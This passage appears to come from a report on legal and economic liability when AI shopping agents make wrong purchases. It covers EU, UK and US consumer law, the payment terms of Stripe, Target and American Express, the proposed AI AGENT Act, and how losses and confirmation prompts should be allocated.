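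Both also require strong customer authentication for most online payments that the customer starts. The bank checks at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The approval applies to a specific amount and payee. It is good evidence that the customer agreed to pay a hotel €180, but it doesn't show whether they wanted the night the agent booked.

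A user who won't be present when an agent makes a purchase has to authenticate in advance, and later payments have to fit an exemption or a permission the user has already given. Under European law, a user who didn't approve an exact amount can ask their bank for a refund within eight weeks if the merchant takes more than they could reasonably have expected. This right covers card payments but not bank transfers that the agent starts itself. It also concerns only the amount, and a user who set a limit of €120 would struggle to argue that a charge of €118 was unexpected.

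The right to cancel is usually more useful when the agent has made a bad choice. A consumer who buys goods online in the EU or the UK generally has 14 days after delivery to cancel without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. The right doesn't cover fresh food, made-to-order goods, or hotel rooms and event tickets for a particular date, so it doesn't help a user whose agent books a hotel for the wrong night. The US has no general equivalent.

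Online shops must also make consumers explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges them to pay, typically with a clearly labelled button. If a shop doesn't, the order doesn't bind the consumer. Legislators wrote this rule for a person pressing the button. If a court decided that an agent's click didn't count as the consumer's acknowledgement, merchants would bear the loss on many human-not-present purchases.

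### Section 75 and the Competition and Markets Authority

Section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company jointly liable when a seller misrepresents an item or breaks the contract. It covers items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. Chargeback, which reverses a card payment under the card network's rules, can cover cheaper items and debit card payments. The consumer group Which? has said it isn't yet known whether either protection applies to purchases through an AI platform, according to Media Drum World.

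Section 75 may not cover some purchases made by agents, because it requires a connection between the card issuer and the seller, and a company in the middle can break that connection. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) describe one such arrangement. In some agent purchases through Stripe's wallet, Link, Stripe pays the merchant with a separate payment method and the user reimburses Stripe. Link doesn't list Britain among the countries where this agent wallet is available, but the same doubt would apply to a similar British service.

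Even if Section 75 applies, it won't help a user whose agent ordered the wrong thing, because a seller that delivers exactly what the agent ordered has neither broken the contract nor misrepresented anything. Section 75 would protect a user whose agent bought a faulty laptop, but not one whose agent bought a good laptop with the wrong keyboard.

In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer protection regulator, published guidance on AI agents. As Which? summarises it, a retailer is responsible for its own agent even if another company built it. The agent in the pizza trial belonged to Papa John's, so Papa John's would presumably have been responsible for a wrong order. But Muse acts for the shopper, and the guidance doesn't directly settle who pays when a shopper's own assistant misreads an instruction.

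According to Media Drum World, WIRED reported that the CMA also made Meta change its UK terms for Muse. Meta must now use "reasonable skill and care" in providing the service. Meta also warns in the terms that Muse may produce inaccurate output or fail to complete actions as the user intended. A user would therefore probably have to show that Meta was careless, and a wrong purchase alone wouldn't prove that. Carelessness is hard to prove without access to Meta's tests and records.

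The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, is unlikely to help the user. People can claim under it for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for money spent on the wrong thing.

### What Target, Stripe and American Express promise

Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) allow only agents that both the American retailer and the customer have approved. Purchases by such an agent "are considered transactions authorized by you", though another sentence covers only actions "within the scope of your approved permissions". Target also promises that, when evaluating a dispute, it will consider the permissions in force at the time. A customer therefore has an argument against bearing the loss if the agent broke a limit recorded in their Target account, but a much weaker one if they gave the limit only in a chat with the agent, because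 Target never saw it.

Stripe's terms, in force since 20 October 2026, go further. A user who connects an agent to Link authorises its transactions even if they "differ from your provided instructions" or result from "bugs, hallucinations and/or misinterpretations". The only exception is for Stripe's own technical failures. Stripe also declares that the agent is an "electronic agent" under UETA and that its transactions bind the user.

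Stripe excludes these purchases from its own protection against unauthorised transactions. But customers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so the exclusion wouldn't defeat a claim if a court decided that the Act protected them.

Link offers refunds of up to \$500 for duplicate charges, charges after the user has disconnected the agent, and charges without the user's biometric approval. It won't review a claim that the agent picked the wrong product, and sends the user to the agent's provider instead.

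Muse users get more protection. The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout* reports that Muse was the first agent covered by Link's purchase protections, which include free returns of up to \$250 per claim and a refund guarantee of up to \$1,000, according to Link's *What’s covered with protections?*. Free returns would remove most of the cost of a wrong pair of shoes. But Link's *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?* excludes airline and event tickets, perishables, personalised items and second-hand goods. Users can't easily reverse many of these purchases, so the guarantee doesn't cover the purchases where an agent's mistake costs the most.

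Insurance companies fund these benefits. Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026) says Stripe has no obligation to pay if the insurer doesn't. The September terms limit the benefits to US residents, but Link's help pages promise them wherever Muse is available. A British Muse user can't tell from this whether they are covered.

American Express has made the clearest promise to pay for an agent's mistakes, but the cover hasn't started yet. In *The next generation of commerce*, the company says it will "in the future" protect US cardholders from charges caused by agent error. The agent must be registered and have sent American Express a record of what the cardholder approved, and the cardholder must first try to return the item. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable costs.

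Kiplinger describes American Express as the only credit card provider offering such protection. That is premature, because ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the system for recording the customer's instructions had no live integrations in October.

The promise also covers only a purchase that "deviates from" what the cardholder approved. American Express may reject claims about subjective requests, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. A cardholder should have a good claim if an agent spends \$250 against a \$200 limit, but probably not if it stays within the limit and picks restricted-view concert seats that the cardholder hadn't ruled out.

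Mușat (2026) reports in *American Express’s ACE Developer Kit* that American Express will also protect merchants from chargebacks when the agent made the error within a properly authorised transaction. If an attacker has taken over the agent, American Express will treat the purchase as fraud.

### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), a U.S. Senate bill, would give providers of AI agents legal duties to users. It isn't law. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

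The bill concerns "custodial user agents", which users authorise to deal with large online platforms for them. The *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) from Senator Mark Warner's office, published in June, defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. Under the draft, an agent would have to:

- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations
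- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person
- avoid foreseeable harm to the user, and not benefit itself at their expense
- keep real-time records and show them to the user on request
- protect the user's data and not use it for advertising
- get the user's express permission before passing its authority to another company's agent.

Providers couldn't remove these duties through their terms of service or by asking users to consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could deregister a provider that broke them, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

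That would give providers a strong reason to avoid errors that affect many people, but it wouldn't necessarily get anyone their money back. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill as introduced doesn't settle when an agent can bind its user, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share a loss. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than they expected. The user could argue that the agent ignored their reasonable expectations, but they would still owe the hotel.

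Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill is written for agents that use a separate entrance to each platform and doesn't address agents that control a browser and act as the user. Muse works through its own browser, so it is unclear how well the bill would fit it. The June draft also treats a person who runs an agent for themselves as its provider. Someone like Summer Yue, who ran OpenClaw on her own Mac mini, would have had to register with the FTC and would have owed a provider's duties to herself.

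### Who should pay?

Whoever pays for mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Suppose an agent's provider can add a check that costs $k$ per purchase and lowers the chance of a wrong purchase by $\Delta$. If a wrong purchase costs $L$ and the provider bears a share $s$ of that loss, the check pays for itself when

$$s\,\Delta\,L > k.$$

Suppose a check costs 5 cents per purchase and cuts wrong orders from 4% to 1%. If each wrong order costs \$10 to return, the check prevents 30 cents of losses per purchase. Adding it directly saves the provider money only if the provider bears more than a sixth of those losses. A provider might also add the check to compete for shoppers, but shoppers can't easily compare how often different agents make mistakes.

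Making users pay for an agent's mistakes encourages them to give clear instructions and set tight limits, since they know what they want and can set a budget. It also discourages false claims. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that advises retailers, warns that shoppers could blame an agent to reverse purchases they regret. But users can't inspect the model or add a check to it. Yan's participants also let through a lot of overreach when they wrote the rules themselves, so bearing the loss might not make users much better at preventing mistakes.

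The agent's provider designs the permission screens, chooses the model and can learn from every customer's mistakes, so it has the most ways to prevent an agent from exceeding a limit or buying on weak evidence. It has less control over vague requests. Making the provider fully liable could lead it to ask for confirmation constantly or refuse useful tasks, and a small or volunteer-run project might be unable to pay at all.

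Merchants control their listings and can state their returns policies in a form that software can read. They should bear the loss when a misleading listing leads an agent to buy the wrong item, or when they skip a check they agreed to make. It would be harder to justify charging a merchant that shipped what the agent ordered and never saw the user's instructions. Merchants charged in such cases might block agents or raise prices.

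The payment firm could bear the loss. A bank or card issuer can refund the customer quickly, spread the cost over many purchases and cut off agents that make too many errors. The \$50 cap already gives US card issuers a reason to detect fraud. But a bank can't tell whether shoes fit, so if it had to cover every disappointing purchase, it would probably decline more payments or charge more for them. American Express avoids this by limiting its promise to instructions it can check.

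Who bears the loss should depend on the type of mistake. Payment firms are well placed to cover losses from stolen credentials. They could also refund a user whose agent was deceived, then try to recover the money from the seller. The agent's provider should normally pay when the agent breaks a clear limit, unless the merchant caused the error by skipping a check. If the agent stays within its limits but chooses poorly, it seems reasonable for the user to bear the cost of a return, as they would after choosing badly themselves. The provider should pay instead if it was careless.

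This division of losses depends on good records. A user may need the provider's copy of an instruction to win a claim against the provider. A rule that presumed providers were at fault when they couldn't produce the instruction would give them a reason to keep copies.

### Does a confirmation protect the user?

A final confirmation can prevent a mistake, but it can also make the user responsible for any mistake they miss. Media Drum World warns British shoppers that tapping "yes" on a wrong order may make it harder to argue that the mistake wasn't theirs. Similarly, in the US, UETA lets people who shop without an agent cancel after a typing error only if the seller's software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it, so a confirmation page can remove that right.

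Suppose an agent is about to book a \$180 non-refundable room that has a 10% chance of being the wrong one, and the user would catch half of such mistakes if asked. The table shows the average loss under two rules, not counting the user's effort in answering.

| Rule | User's loss without a question | User's loss with a question | Provider's loss without a question | Provider's loss with a question |
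|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user always pays | \$18 | \$9 | \$0 | \$0 |
| The provider pays unless the user confirmed | \$18 less \$18, or \$0 | \$9 | \$18 | \$0 |

Asking the question halves the total loss under both rules. It protects the user if they would have to pay anyway, but makes them \$9 worse off if the provider would otherwise have to pay.

The second rule also encourages too many questions. If an item has the same 10% chance of being wrong and costs \$10 to return, the provider saves \$1 on average by asking. If the user catches only a fifth of mistakes, asking prevents an average of 20 cents of loss but takes perhaps \$2 worth of the user's time and attention. The provider would still ask, and the extra requests would add to approval fatigue.

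For wrong choices, Link's current terms are close to the first rule, because the user pays whether or not they were asked. Link's confirmation is a weak safeguard against those choices. Link tells users that they are approving only the proposed amount and that they remain responsible even if the agent buys "a different product than was initially surfaced to you". A user could read the request carefully, approve \$60 for a blue shirt and end up paying for a red one.

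A fairer rule would hold users only to what the request showed them. Approving a request that showed just the amount would cover only the amount. The provider could reasonably rely on the user's approval if the request showed the exact item, the full price and the refund terms from the merchant's checkout. This rule would reward providers for writing informative requests, but people in Hossain and colleagues' study still approved some unsafe requests under the most informative design. For an expensive purchase that the user can't reverse, there is a good case for making the provider share the loss even after a clear confirmation, so that it still has a reason to catch mistakes users miss.
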